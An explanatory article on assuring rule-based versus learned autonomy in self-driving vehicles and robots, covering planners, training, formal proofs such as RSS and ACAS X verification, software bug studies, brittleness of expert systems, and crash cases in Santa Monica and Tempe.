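# Learned and rule-based autonomy: which can be assured, and which copes with the unexpected, in self-driving vehicles and robots

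## What are learned and rule-based autonomy, and what does it mean to assure them?

An autonomous vehicle or robot chooses its own movements from sensor data, without a person steering it from moment to moment. Its software can be rule-based or learned. In a rule-based system, also called symbolic or knowledge-based, people write the behaviour as explicit rules, models, logic or search procedures. In a learned system, often called sub-symbolic, the behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, usually those of a neural network. Assuring either kind of system means establishing enough evidence to justify confidence that it is acceptably safe in its intended use. The usual view is that rule-based systems are easier to assure and learned systems cope better with the variety of the world.

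### One street, stage by stage

A car is driving at 17 miles per hour past a van parked at the kerb when a child hidden behind the van steps into the road. Something similar happened on January 23, 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the US road-safety regulator's investigation, describes how a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries.

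*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the modular pipeline, the classical way of dividing the driving task. Sensing collects raw data, perception turns it into a description of the scene, prediction forecasts how other road users will move over the next few seconds, planning chooses the car's motion, and control converts that motion into steering, throttle and braking.

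Sensing relies mostly on physics and works the same way in rule-based and learned systems. Cameras record images, while radar and lidar (a scanner that times reflected laser pulses) measure distances.

Rule-based and learned software differ at the perception stage. A hand-written detector can work on the cloud of points that the lidar returns. It deletes the points on the road surface, groups remaining points that lie closer together than a set distance, and draws a box around each group. ROS Index, a public catalogue of robot software, lists a ground filter and a cluster detector as packages under Autoware, an open-source driving system. Both the method and one of its weaknesses are easy to understand. A child pressed against the van may fall into the same group as the van because the gap between them is smaller than the set distance. A trained network takes the image or the point cloud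 and outputs boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.83". It has no line of code describing what a child looks like, but it may well separate the child from the van if its training examples included enough half-hidden people.

A hand-written prediction rule might assume that the child will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. A network trained on recordings of real pedestrians can predict several possible paths and give each a probability. Control can also be hand-written or learned. A formula can set the brake in proportion to the gap between actual and planned speed, or a network can output the brake command directly.

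### How a rule-based planner chooses

TIER IV's *Behavior Velocity Planner*, part of the Autoware family, adjusts the car's speed to the traffic rules using separate modules, including ones for crosswalks, stop lines, traffic lights and "occlusion spots". The occlusion-spot module handles cases like the parked van. According to Autoware's *Occlusion Spot*, it compares how long a hidden pedestrian would need to reach the car's path with how long the car would need to reach the same point. Suppose the edge of the van is 1.5 metres from the car's path and the engineers have set the pedestrian's speed at 1.5 metres per second. The pedestrian would need one second, while a car 15 metres away at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) would need about two. The pedestrian could get there first, so the module takes the spot into account and plans a lower speed.

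How much lower follows from the brakes. Leaving aside the limit on how abruptly braking may build up, which the Autoware module includes, a car at speed *v* with response delay *t* and deceleration *a* comes to rest after a distance of

*v·t + v²/(2a)*

With an illustrative delay of half a second before braking and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car at 17 mph needs 9.6 metres to stop. If the child appears 6 metres ahead, the car reaches the child at about 13 mph. To stop within 6 metres, it has to pass the van at no more than about 12.6 mph.

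Many planners go further and generate a set of candidate motions, which they then filter and score. Take three candidates for the van: hold 17 mph, ease off to 12 mph, or halt before the van and creep past. A constraint is a condition that no candidate may break. "Able to stop within 6 metres" eliminates the first. A cost function ranks what remains, for instance

*J = w₁ × time lost + w₂ × harshness of braking + w₃ × closeness to hazards*

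where engineers choose the weights *w*. Easing off to 12 mph loses a second or two and halting loses more, so with ordinary weights the planner eases off. An engineer who finds the car too timid or too bold can change a weight and calculate beforehand which decisions will flip.

The weights and limits also reflect a compromise. The Autoware module limits how much the car slows down and sets a minimum permitted speed. Such limits make sense because, as Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues point out, a car can come to a permanent halt in a heavily obstructed street if its planner assumes that someone may run out of every hidden space at top speed. They propose a planner that uses the probability of a hidden person instead.

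### What training puts in the place of rules

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps between them. The numbers by which it multiplies are its parameters, or weights. Training begins with weights that produce useless output. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired answer, and expresses the discrepancy as a single number, the loss *L*. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

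*θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)*

Here *θ* is all the weights together and *η* is the step size. The program repeats this over a great many examples.

For driving, networks are often trained to do what human drivers did, a method called imitation learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common second phase, reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions, largely in simulation, and training adjusts the weights further to favour rewarded outcomes, such as wide safety margins. If the recorded drivers slowed down beside parked vans, the trained network will probably slow down too, although nobody wrote that behaviour. The Autoware module has a parameter named `pedestrian_vel`, in metres per second, which an engineer can look up and dispute. In a network, the tendency to slow for vans is spread over many of its millions or billions of weights, with no name or unit attached. Bloomfield and Rushby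 (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say the hope behind training is that a system that works on its training examples will also work on all similar ones, but that no strong method exists to guarantee this.

Engineers can train a perception network on its own and leave the planner hand-written. In an end-to-end system, they train the whole chain from sensor data to planned motion together, so an error in the final plan changes weights all the way back to the first stage of image processing. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why this is attractive in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Engineers tune a separate perception module for detection, which is only loosely related to driving well, and the module's output discards much of what the sensors recorded. Suppose the camera records a pair of shoes beneath the van, but the detector reports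 no pedestrian. A modular planner then receives nothing about the shoes, whereas in an end-to-end system the same pixels can still lower the planned speed. But the car may then slow down without any internal record of "pedestrian behind van" that an engineer could check.

The term "end-to-end" covers a wide range of designs. Most narrowly, it means a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. Guan and colleagues apply it to any learned system trained toward the final driving action, and many of these systems keep maps of occupied space, lists of objects, and even safety filters. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) likewise describes end-to-end methods that learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks, which makes them easier to interpret and more robust. The label therefore describes how engineers trained a system but gives little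 indication of how much of its interior they can inspect.

### The vocabulary of assurance

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Many specifications pair an assumption with a guarantee, as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop on verification and robotics. For the van, the guarantee might be that it will stop before contact, on the assumption that any pedestrian appears at least 6 metres ahead and that the brakes respond within half a second and slow the van at 5 metres per second squared.

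Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. One way is to test the speed rule at a number of speeds. Another is a formal proof, which shows mathematically that a property holds for every case a model covers. The proof here is that the rule permits only speeds for which *v·t + v²/(2a)*, the distance the car covers before it halts, is at most 6 metres. So the car halts within 6 metres from any permitted speed, including speeds that nobody tested.

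Validation means showing that the specification and the system suit the real world. The proof cannot show this, because a child may appear only 4 metres ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people can in principle verify a system with perfect accuracy but cannot validate one that way, and they regard assumptions about the environment as often the most error-prone part of the work. The Santa Monica crash shows the difference. According to Waymo, its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Education Week, 2026). If this account is right, detection and braking may have worked as designed, and the open question is whether 17 mph was a sensible speed at that spot. NHTSA's investigation largely concerns this question. It is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time and how Waymo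 intended it to behave in such places.

One remedy for a doubtful assumption is to restrict where the car may go. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system may operate. An operator might allow the car on dry streets with speed limits below 30 mph, and keep it off school streets in the early morning. Farrell and colleagues observe that many deployed systems are reliable only within such limits, and they think this is often a sound engineering choice.

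Assurance covers all of this together. Bloomfield and Rushby define an assured system as one for which there are good reasons to believe that certain harmful behaviours will not occur, or will occur no more often than a stated low rate, such as once in a million demands. A safety case sets out those reasons as a structured argument supported by evidence. Here, the main claim is that, on its permitted streets, the car hits people who step out from behind parked vehicles no more often than some stated rate. Narrower claims about the detector, the speed rule and the brakes support it. The argument for the speed rule can rest on the proof above, plus evidence for its assumptions. If the detector is a network, the argument for it will rest mostly on test results.

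Test results are less informative when conditions change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it encounters in use. For example, engineers recorded pedestrians on summer afternoons, but the child at the van wears a bulky costume at dusk in the snow. The car's own driving can also cause the shift. Guan and colleagues describe how a network that strays a little from what human drivers do enters situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors, and the errors compound. If the recorded drivers always gave vans a metre of room, a car that has drifted to within 40 centimetres of one has few examples to follow.

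Brittleness is a tendency to lose a lot of performance after a small or unforeseen change. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) attributes it to any algorithm that cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. The paper's driving examples concern learned vision, such as lane markings half covered by snow or a sign partly behind a branch, but the definition fits hand-written code equally well. Autoware's documentation treats people darting out from behind a guard rail or a moving vehicle as cases that a planner cannot reasonably take into account, and a single threshold speed decides which vehicles count as stopped. The preliminary findings on Waymo's collision with a pedestrian in Santa Monica call that kind of threshold into question. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing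 school bus* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board used video to describe a queue of five vehicles at a junction, with the child getting out of the last one and crossing in front of it. Waymo runs its own software, so the findings don't show how Autoware's module would have performed. But under a rule like Autoware's, whether the planner treats a car creeping forward in a queue as something that could hide a pedestrian depends on a threshold chosen with parked cars in mind.

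### The common claim, and the machines it has to fit

Farrell and colleagues present the common claim as a compromise that developers make, in which symbolic approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify, while sub-symbolic approaches typically scale better. Scaling to larger and messier problems is a weaker achievement than behaving safely in an unforeseen one. DARPA (2022), the US defence research agency, put both halves of the claim more strongly when it invited proposals for combining the two methods. It said that machine learning lacks transparency, interpretability and robustness, while systems built on symbolic reasoning "can be assured but are not robust" to real-world uncertainty. DARPA had some reason to emphasise each method's faults, because it was launching a programme to combine them.

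Researchers disagree about both which systems can be assured and which cope with the unexpected. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that symbolic systems are so easy to assure. Even if a program's logic is flawless, its conclusions are only as sound as its premises, which may come from an informal model that nobody has validated. They recall the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules were reasonable individually but could be inconsistent or incomplete together. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the rule-based pipeline brittle in city traffic and argue that large driving networks generalise better because their training exposes them to far more situations. They advocate this learned approach and rely on early evidence from commercial use. Five years earlier, Cummings had called learned systems brittle, based on evidence from older networks.

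Most deployed machines contain both learned and rule-based software. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that even in the classical pipeline, a single module may combine signal processing with machine learning. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables, using neural networks to interpret its sonar and behaviour trees, which are explicit branching plans, to manage its mission. Of the eleven case studies in their report, only this one and a fire-fighting drone clearly give learned perception a main role. That probably reflects the workshop's participants, many of them specialists in formal verification, more than robots at large. Autoware keeps a validation step independent of its planning modules, so that a minimum level of safety remains when someone replaces a planner.

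Developers therefore usually need to ask which approach they can assure for each component, and the answers depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby separate the perception subsystem, which builds the car's model of its surroundings, from the action subsystem, which uses that model to decide what to do. Conventional, well-verified code can often check the actions, but in a self-driving car that code generally relies on a perception network's model of the street. If the network fails to report the child, the braking rule runs correctly on a model that omits her.

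## What can be proved about a rule-based controller, and what does the proof leave out?

The proof for the parked van was short because the engineers had written down everything it needed: the speeds the car may have, how braking changes its position, and the 6 metres it must not exceed. Engineers specify larger rule-based controllers in the same way. They name the states the controller can be in, define when it may pass from one to another (the transition relation), and write the required behaviour as a property that is either true or false of any sequence of states. Whether the controller can ever break the property is then a mathematical question. Engineers can answer it by model checking, in which a computer searches all the states the controller can reach, or by deductive proof, in which they reason about all the states at once, usually with software that checks each step.

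### Model checking: vehicles that ask before joining

In a vehicle platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically, normally about 5 metres apart. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader's software signals a vehicle in the line to open a gap of about 17 metres, then sends the joining vehicle an agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand, and then automatic speed control takes over. Automatic steering starts once the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one in front.

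A toy version of the joining vehicle needs four yes-or-no facts: agreement received, lane changed, automatic speed on, automatic steering on. That makes 16 combinations. All four facts start at "no", and the rules let each become "yes" only after the one before it. The property to be proved is that the vehicle never changes lane without agreement. A model checker starts from the initial state, lists every state the rules allow next, repeats this for each new state, and stops when it finds no more. Here it finds five reachable states, none of which combines a lane change with a missing agreement, so the property holds. If a programmer forgets to make the lane change wait for the agreement, the search reaches a forbidden state in one step, and the checker prints the path to it, called a counterexample. The method is hard to apply to large systems because every further yes-or-no fact doubles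 the number of combinations, and 40 facts make about a trillion.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to a working program. They wrote each vehicle's decision-maker as an agent with explicit beliefs (stored facts about the world), goals and plans. One plan starts a lane change only if the agent believes that the leader has agreed. Their model checker, AJPF, ran this program against all combinations of incoming messages and sensor reports, which took around 12 hours. It confirmed that the agent never starts a lane change without that belief, and never switches on automatic steering unless it believes the vehicle is close enough. It also confirmed that if the agent asks to join, receives agreement and is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts to change lane.

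AJPF was too slow to check several vehicles together and could not handle time. Kamali and colleagues therefore built a simpler model of the platoon by hand, with clocks but without the agents' internal reasoning, and checked it with a second tool, Uppaal. Checking a leader and three vehicles took less than 3 seconds. They verified that a vehicle receives permission to change lane only after another has made room for it, and that a completed join takes between 50 and 90 seconds. They then proved that the results from the two tools combine into one result about the whole platoon, as long as the simplified parts in each check allow everything the real parts can do.

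The strength of this work is that AJPF examined the program that controls the vehicles, both in simulation and on the road vehicle the team was developing, rather than a description of it. But the properties concern what the agent believes. If a faulty sensor reports a distance of 15 metres when the true distance is 60, the agent can switch on automatic steering much too early without violating any property that AJPF checked. The researchers also left out the procedures for keeping the platoon safe during a short communication delay and for dissolving it after a long one. Adding them created so many states that AJPF could not verify any property. The verified program therefore lacks the code for handling a radio failure, one of the situations where a proof would be most useful.

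### Deductive proof: how far behind should a car stay?

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so a car following another has infinitely many possible states, and no computer can list them all. A deductive proof avoids listing them by using an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every permitted move, and rules out a collision.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, used this approach for a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. RSS is their mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Engineers can build a planner around the rules or use them to override another planner.

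The following distance is calculated for a worst case. The car in front, travelling at speed *v_f*, suddenly brakes at the highest rate expected of it, *b_f*. The car behind, travelling at speed *v_r*, has a response time *ρ* before it brakes, and may accelerate at a rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b_r*.

During the response time the rear car covers *v_r·ρ + ½aρ²* and reaches a speed of *v_r + aρ*. It needs a further *(v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r)* to stop. The front car stops after *v_f²/(2b_f)*. The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

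*d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)*

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because RSS assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front car might. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the beginning or the end.

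Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), one behind the other, when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 25 metres. During a response time of 1 second, the rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, covering 21 metres and reaching 22 metres per second. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The safe distance between the cars is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

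Induction extends this from one braking manoeuvre to a journey of any length. While the gap is at least *d*, the rule does not restrict the rear car. As soon as the gap becomes too small, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response, which is to accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and then brake at *b_r* or harder until the gap is safe again. If the car stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Every dangerous period starts from a gap that was safe a moment earlier, so the formula rules out a collision during that period.

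In traffic, the car calculates the acceleration that each neighbouring vehicle permits and obeys the strictest limit. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that don't conflict. They give the example of a further rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. That rule could require a car to accelerate while the rule about the car in front requires it to brake. Engineers would then have to analyse all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different kind of proof.

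If the road surface allows the rear car to brake at only 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 22 metres per second doubles to 121 metres, and the safe distance becomes 21 + 121 − 25 = 117 metres. The theorem still holds, since it gives the right distance for any braking rate put into it. But if the car still assumes 4 metres per second squared, it will keep a gap of 56.5 metres, and in the worst case it will hit the stopped car in front at about 15.6 metres per second, or 35 mph.

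The front car's brakes matter just as much. If ice limited both cars to 2 metres per second squared, 42 metres would be enough, but the rear car cannot determine how well the front car can brake. Setting no limit on *b_f* is safe, but the rear car must then keep as far back as it would from a stationary car, which raises the distance in the first example from 56.5 to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow like this, and they want regulators to set reasonable values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. That seems sensible, but the car would then have to identify the road surface, which the theorem does not cover.

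Even with the right values, RSS does not guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the vehicles around it drive into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

### Testing an aircraft system against a theorem

RSS was designed to be easy to prove. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, was designed for operational needs, and researchers had to find a way to verify it afterwards. It tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its designers wrote a model of how aircraft are likely to move and assigned a large penalty to near-collisions and a small one to disturbing the pilot. An optimisation program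 then calculated a table of scores for every advisory in every situation. People wrote the model and the penalties, but nobody wrote the individual entries. (Researchers have since trained neural networks to replace the table in a related system for drones.)

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, concluded that the system's table was too large to verify directly. They separately worked out the conditions under which each advisory is safe, proved those conditions correct, and compared the table with them. The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

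For the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the researchers assumed that the pilot accelerates upwards at a minimum of a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest permitted climb is therefore a curve followed by a straight line, and a pilot who follows the advisory will always be on or above it. An intruder is safe if it stays more than 100 feet below this path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally. Intruders above the path have no such guarantee, because the pilot may climb faster. The set of safe positions is called the safe region.

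*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the ACAS X proof as a test case, gives the theorem in a compact form, where *L* means that the current advisory is in its safe region:

`(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol`

The part before the arrow requires a few basic conditions (*init*) and a safe start. The square brackets contain a program, and the formula means that there is no collision (*nocol*) however that program runs. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test *?L* or leaves the old one in force (*skip*). The pilot then chooses an acceleration (*acc*), and the aircraft fly on for any length of time while the pilot complies (*motion*). The star means that the round can repeat any number of times. Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions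 with continuous motion. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort behind the proof at hundreds of hours and describes a method that generates the formula for the safe region automatically.

The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, speed, angle and previous advisory stored in the table. Assuming pilots take 3 seconds to react, Jeannin and colleagues found that in 2.3% of them, about 15 billion, the table gave an advisory outside its safe region although a provably safe one was available. The other 97.7% include situations in which no advisory could meet the safety condition, so not all of them were safe. The 2.3% is a share of the points in a grid, which the designers spaced more closely where danger is greater, so it does not measure the chance of a collision.

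In one counterexample, an intruder is 1,200 feet above the pilot's aircraft and 4,000 feet away, descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two would pass through the same altitude while still more than 1,800 feet apart. ACAS X tells the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 100 feet of it vertically. The researchers traced the problem mainly to a poor estimate, in the system's table, of when the two aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve that part. This is strong evidence that formal methods can be useful even when they do not prove a system safe.

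Many other counterexamples arose because the researchers' model assumed that the pilot follows a single advisory forever, whereas the real system can correct itself a few seconds later. In a longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also accepted advisories that a later one could still make safe. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots were assumed to react. The remaining counterexamples are more worrying because the system may have missed its last good chance to prevent the near-collision.

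The theorem covers every position in a safe region, but Jeannin and colleagues made their comparison only at the grid points. Between those points, ACAS X blends the neighbouring scores, so it can choose an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. The researchers therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes during flight, for example near the ground.

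### Where the model and the world part company

The ACAS X theorem assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Most aircraft usually do, but a pilot who sees another aircraft coming may well turn. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It identifies conditions under which the pilot with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the other pilot does within set limits. Some limits are necessary because nobody can guarantee an escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. The new theorem is also weaker in one respect, because it proves only that a good response exists, which the pilot still has to make, whereas the earlier theorem covered any response that complied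 with the advisory.

Pilots do not always follow the advisory. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany although both carried TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the accident to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. A theorem that assumes pilots comply with the advisory does not apply to a pilot who follows air traffic control against it. Engineers could add disobedient pilots to the model, but they would first have to anticipate them, and if the model allowed enough disobedience, no region could be proved safe.

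Perception causes a similar problem. The ACAS X proof assumes that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly, but real sensors are noisy. A safety margin may cover much of the error for aircraft, which report their positions and fly in mostly empty space. On a street, a wider margin around detected objects does not protect a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

Hardware can also depart from its model. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers had formalised 20 requirements on matters such as collision avoidance and grip force. They used static proofs and monitors that check the requirements while the system runs. Some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation were beyond the limits of the physical test equipment.

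The code may also fail to do what the proved model does. Kamali and colleagues avoided this for their agents by checking the program itself, but that is often impractical. For ACAS X, separate organisations write the specification and the software, and *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019) describes a tool that helps generate tests of whether the two match. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the inventors of RSS gave equations of motion but did not put the rules into formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences logically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rules for following and braking in a straight line. It proves with KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, that cars obeying these rules do not collide, and then turns the proved model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof. This is probably the best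 available way to make code match a proved model, though so far the code has driven only simulated cars.

### Bugs in ordinary driving software

Most hand-written driving code has no such proof. In 2020, Garcia and colleagues published a study of Autoware and Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), they examined developers' changes to the two programs and found 499 bugs, which they sorted into 13 root causes, including faulty algorithms, wrong data and memory errors. The bugs affected 18 kinds of component, among them perception, planning and control, and the symptoms included errors in speed control and in the vehicle's path.

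The count of 499 bugs is limited evidence about hand-written code, because both systems also contain neural networks. It doesn't show how often any of the bugs would cause a crash, and it describes software from before 2020. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) has since examined how developers repair such faults. Even with these limits, the count shows that driving code isn't necessarily correct just because people wrote it and can read it.

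A second study in the survey separates the two kinds of software better. Tang and colleagues collected 235 bugs from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that relies on a neural network to interpret the road, and put faults in the network in their own category. The largest category, with 31% of the bugs, concerned the interface between OpenPilot and different models of car, and another 26% concerned planning and control. So more than half of the recorded bugs were outside the network. The network was not necessarily more reliable, because a wrong line of code is easier to recognise and report as a bug than a poor output from a network. But the bugs show how much could go wrong in places that a proof of a following-distance rule would never reach, such as the code that passes a brake command to a particular make of car.

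Automated testing finds bugs of this kind without waiting for users to report them. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a tool that keeps altering simulated traffic situations in search of bad driving. The tool found 17 bugs in Autoware and 13 in Behavior Agent, a hand-written driver supplied with the CARLA simulator. A vehicle or pedestrian approaching the car from behind or from the side was enough to trigger four of the bugs. The simulator had faults too. In one run, CARLA did not properly apply Autoware's steering commands, so Autoware steered further and further left as the car drifted off its path and eventually hit a building.

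## Why do hand-written systems fail in situations their authors did not foresee?

Even if every bug of this kind were fixed, these systems could still fail. The code may do exactly what its authors intended, but in a situation they did not have in mind. Researchers were complaining about such failures decades before the first driverless taxi, and they called the programs "brittle".

### Expert systems and common sense

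Expert systems are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not detect their own limitations. His main example was MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action, and the program carried out the action if the pattern matched the stored facts about a case. In its intended use, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts.

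MYCIN was completed before doctors understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, and if a user entered a new bacterium like this one, the program replied "unrecognized response". If a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy remarks that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death, so its rules could not take into account how quickly cholera kills. The cholera recommendation is more dangerous than the "unrecognized response" message because it looks like ordinary advice.

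Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to reduce brittleness by giving programs more knowledge. They observed that when specialist knowledge fails, people fall back on general knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. They planned to spend a decade building a very large stock of everyday facts and rules of thumb that a program could reason from, partly by analogy. A program that knew about warfare, for example, might adapt a military tactic to treat an infection. They doubted that machine learning would scale up without such a stock of knowledge to start from. Lenat (1995) recalls that he and Shepherd saw no alternative when they began the project in 1984, though they believed it had little chance of success.

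John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, preferred learning, and in 1986 he published a chapter called *Escaping Brittleness*. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe his method. The program still consists of if-then rules, but it generates new ones by trial and error and gives each a strength. The rules compete to act. When an action brings a reward, the rule behind it gains strength and passes part of the gain to the earlier rules that made the reward possible. In a driving version, the program might begin with a general rule to brake for any object ahead and later acquire a more specific one for drifting plastic bags. Holland argued that new rules would not interfere in familiar situations but would be available in unfamiliar ones. Because a rule earns its strength from results, a car has to try it somewhere, and trying it first on a busy street would be dangerous. Engineers could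 still read the rules that emerged, although they would not have chosen those rules themselves.

Cummings blames the brittleness of learned systems on a lack of the contextual reasoning that knowledge-based methods supply, but one of her examples better fits the older meaning of "brittleness". A driverless shuttle collided with a tractor-trailer whose driver was slowly backing up to gain room and expected the shuttle to back up too. Cummings notes that the shuttle had no rules for this situation and could not drive in reverse.

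### Exceptions without end

The rule that a car may go when the light is green has many exceptions. The car should not go if a pedestrian is still in the crosswalk, an ambulance is coming through on red, a fire hose is lying across the road, or the queue beyond the junction leaves no room. It should also not go if a police officer is holding up a hand, unless the officer is signalling to a different lane. No finite list of conditions is enough to guarantee that an everyday rule gives the right result, which researchers call the qualification problem. The exceptions also interact. A list of 40 exceptions contains 780 pairs, and the right behaviour with an ambulance behind the car and a pedestrian in front of it may not follow from either entry alone.

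Logicians have developed a partial remedy called default reasoning. Engineers write the rule as

`green ∧ ¬abnormal → go`

which means that the car goes if the light is green and nothing is abnormal. The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless it can derive the opposite from the facts it has. Engineers can later add that a hose on the road is abnormal without touching the main rule. This makes the exceptions much easier to maintain, but until somebody adds that line the car will drive over the hose, because the program treats every unlisted situation as normal. A formal proof would not expose the gap, because it would cover only the listed exceptions.

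### Things without a category

A hand-written rule can refer only to things the program has a category for. Suppose a car's perception software labels every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or fixed obstacle, and a mattress slides off the roof of the car ahead. If the software labels the mattress a fixed obstacle, the planner will treat it as stationary in mid-air and may steer towards the place where it will land.

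The rules have no term for a falling object, so an engineer has to add one, make the perception software recognise such objects, and revise every rule that should treat them differently. Adding an exception to a planning rule is not enough. The system is also limited to the actions its engineers included. Even if the shuttle had recognised what the truck driver wanted, reversing was not among the motions it could choose.

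### Tempe, 2018: discarding an object's past

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division, with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

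| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
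| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its category. It discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's category. Suppose a person 5 metres from the car's path is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. Half a second later she is 4.3 metres away, and the software can use the two positions to calculate her speed and predict that she will reach the path in about three seconds. If it then changes her category and deletes the first position, it can no longer calculate her speed and predicts that she will stay where she is. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary even if it had their earlier positions.

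Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough. When the label briefly stayed the same, the software assigned Herzberg the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle, following its lane, and predicted that she would continue along the lane next to the car's. The software gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her crossing from her speed if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian, but the NTSB found that its design did not account for jaywalkers.

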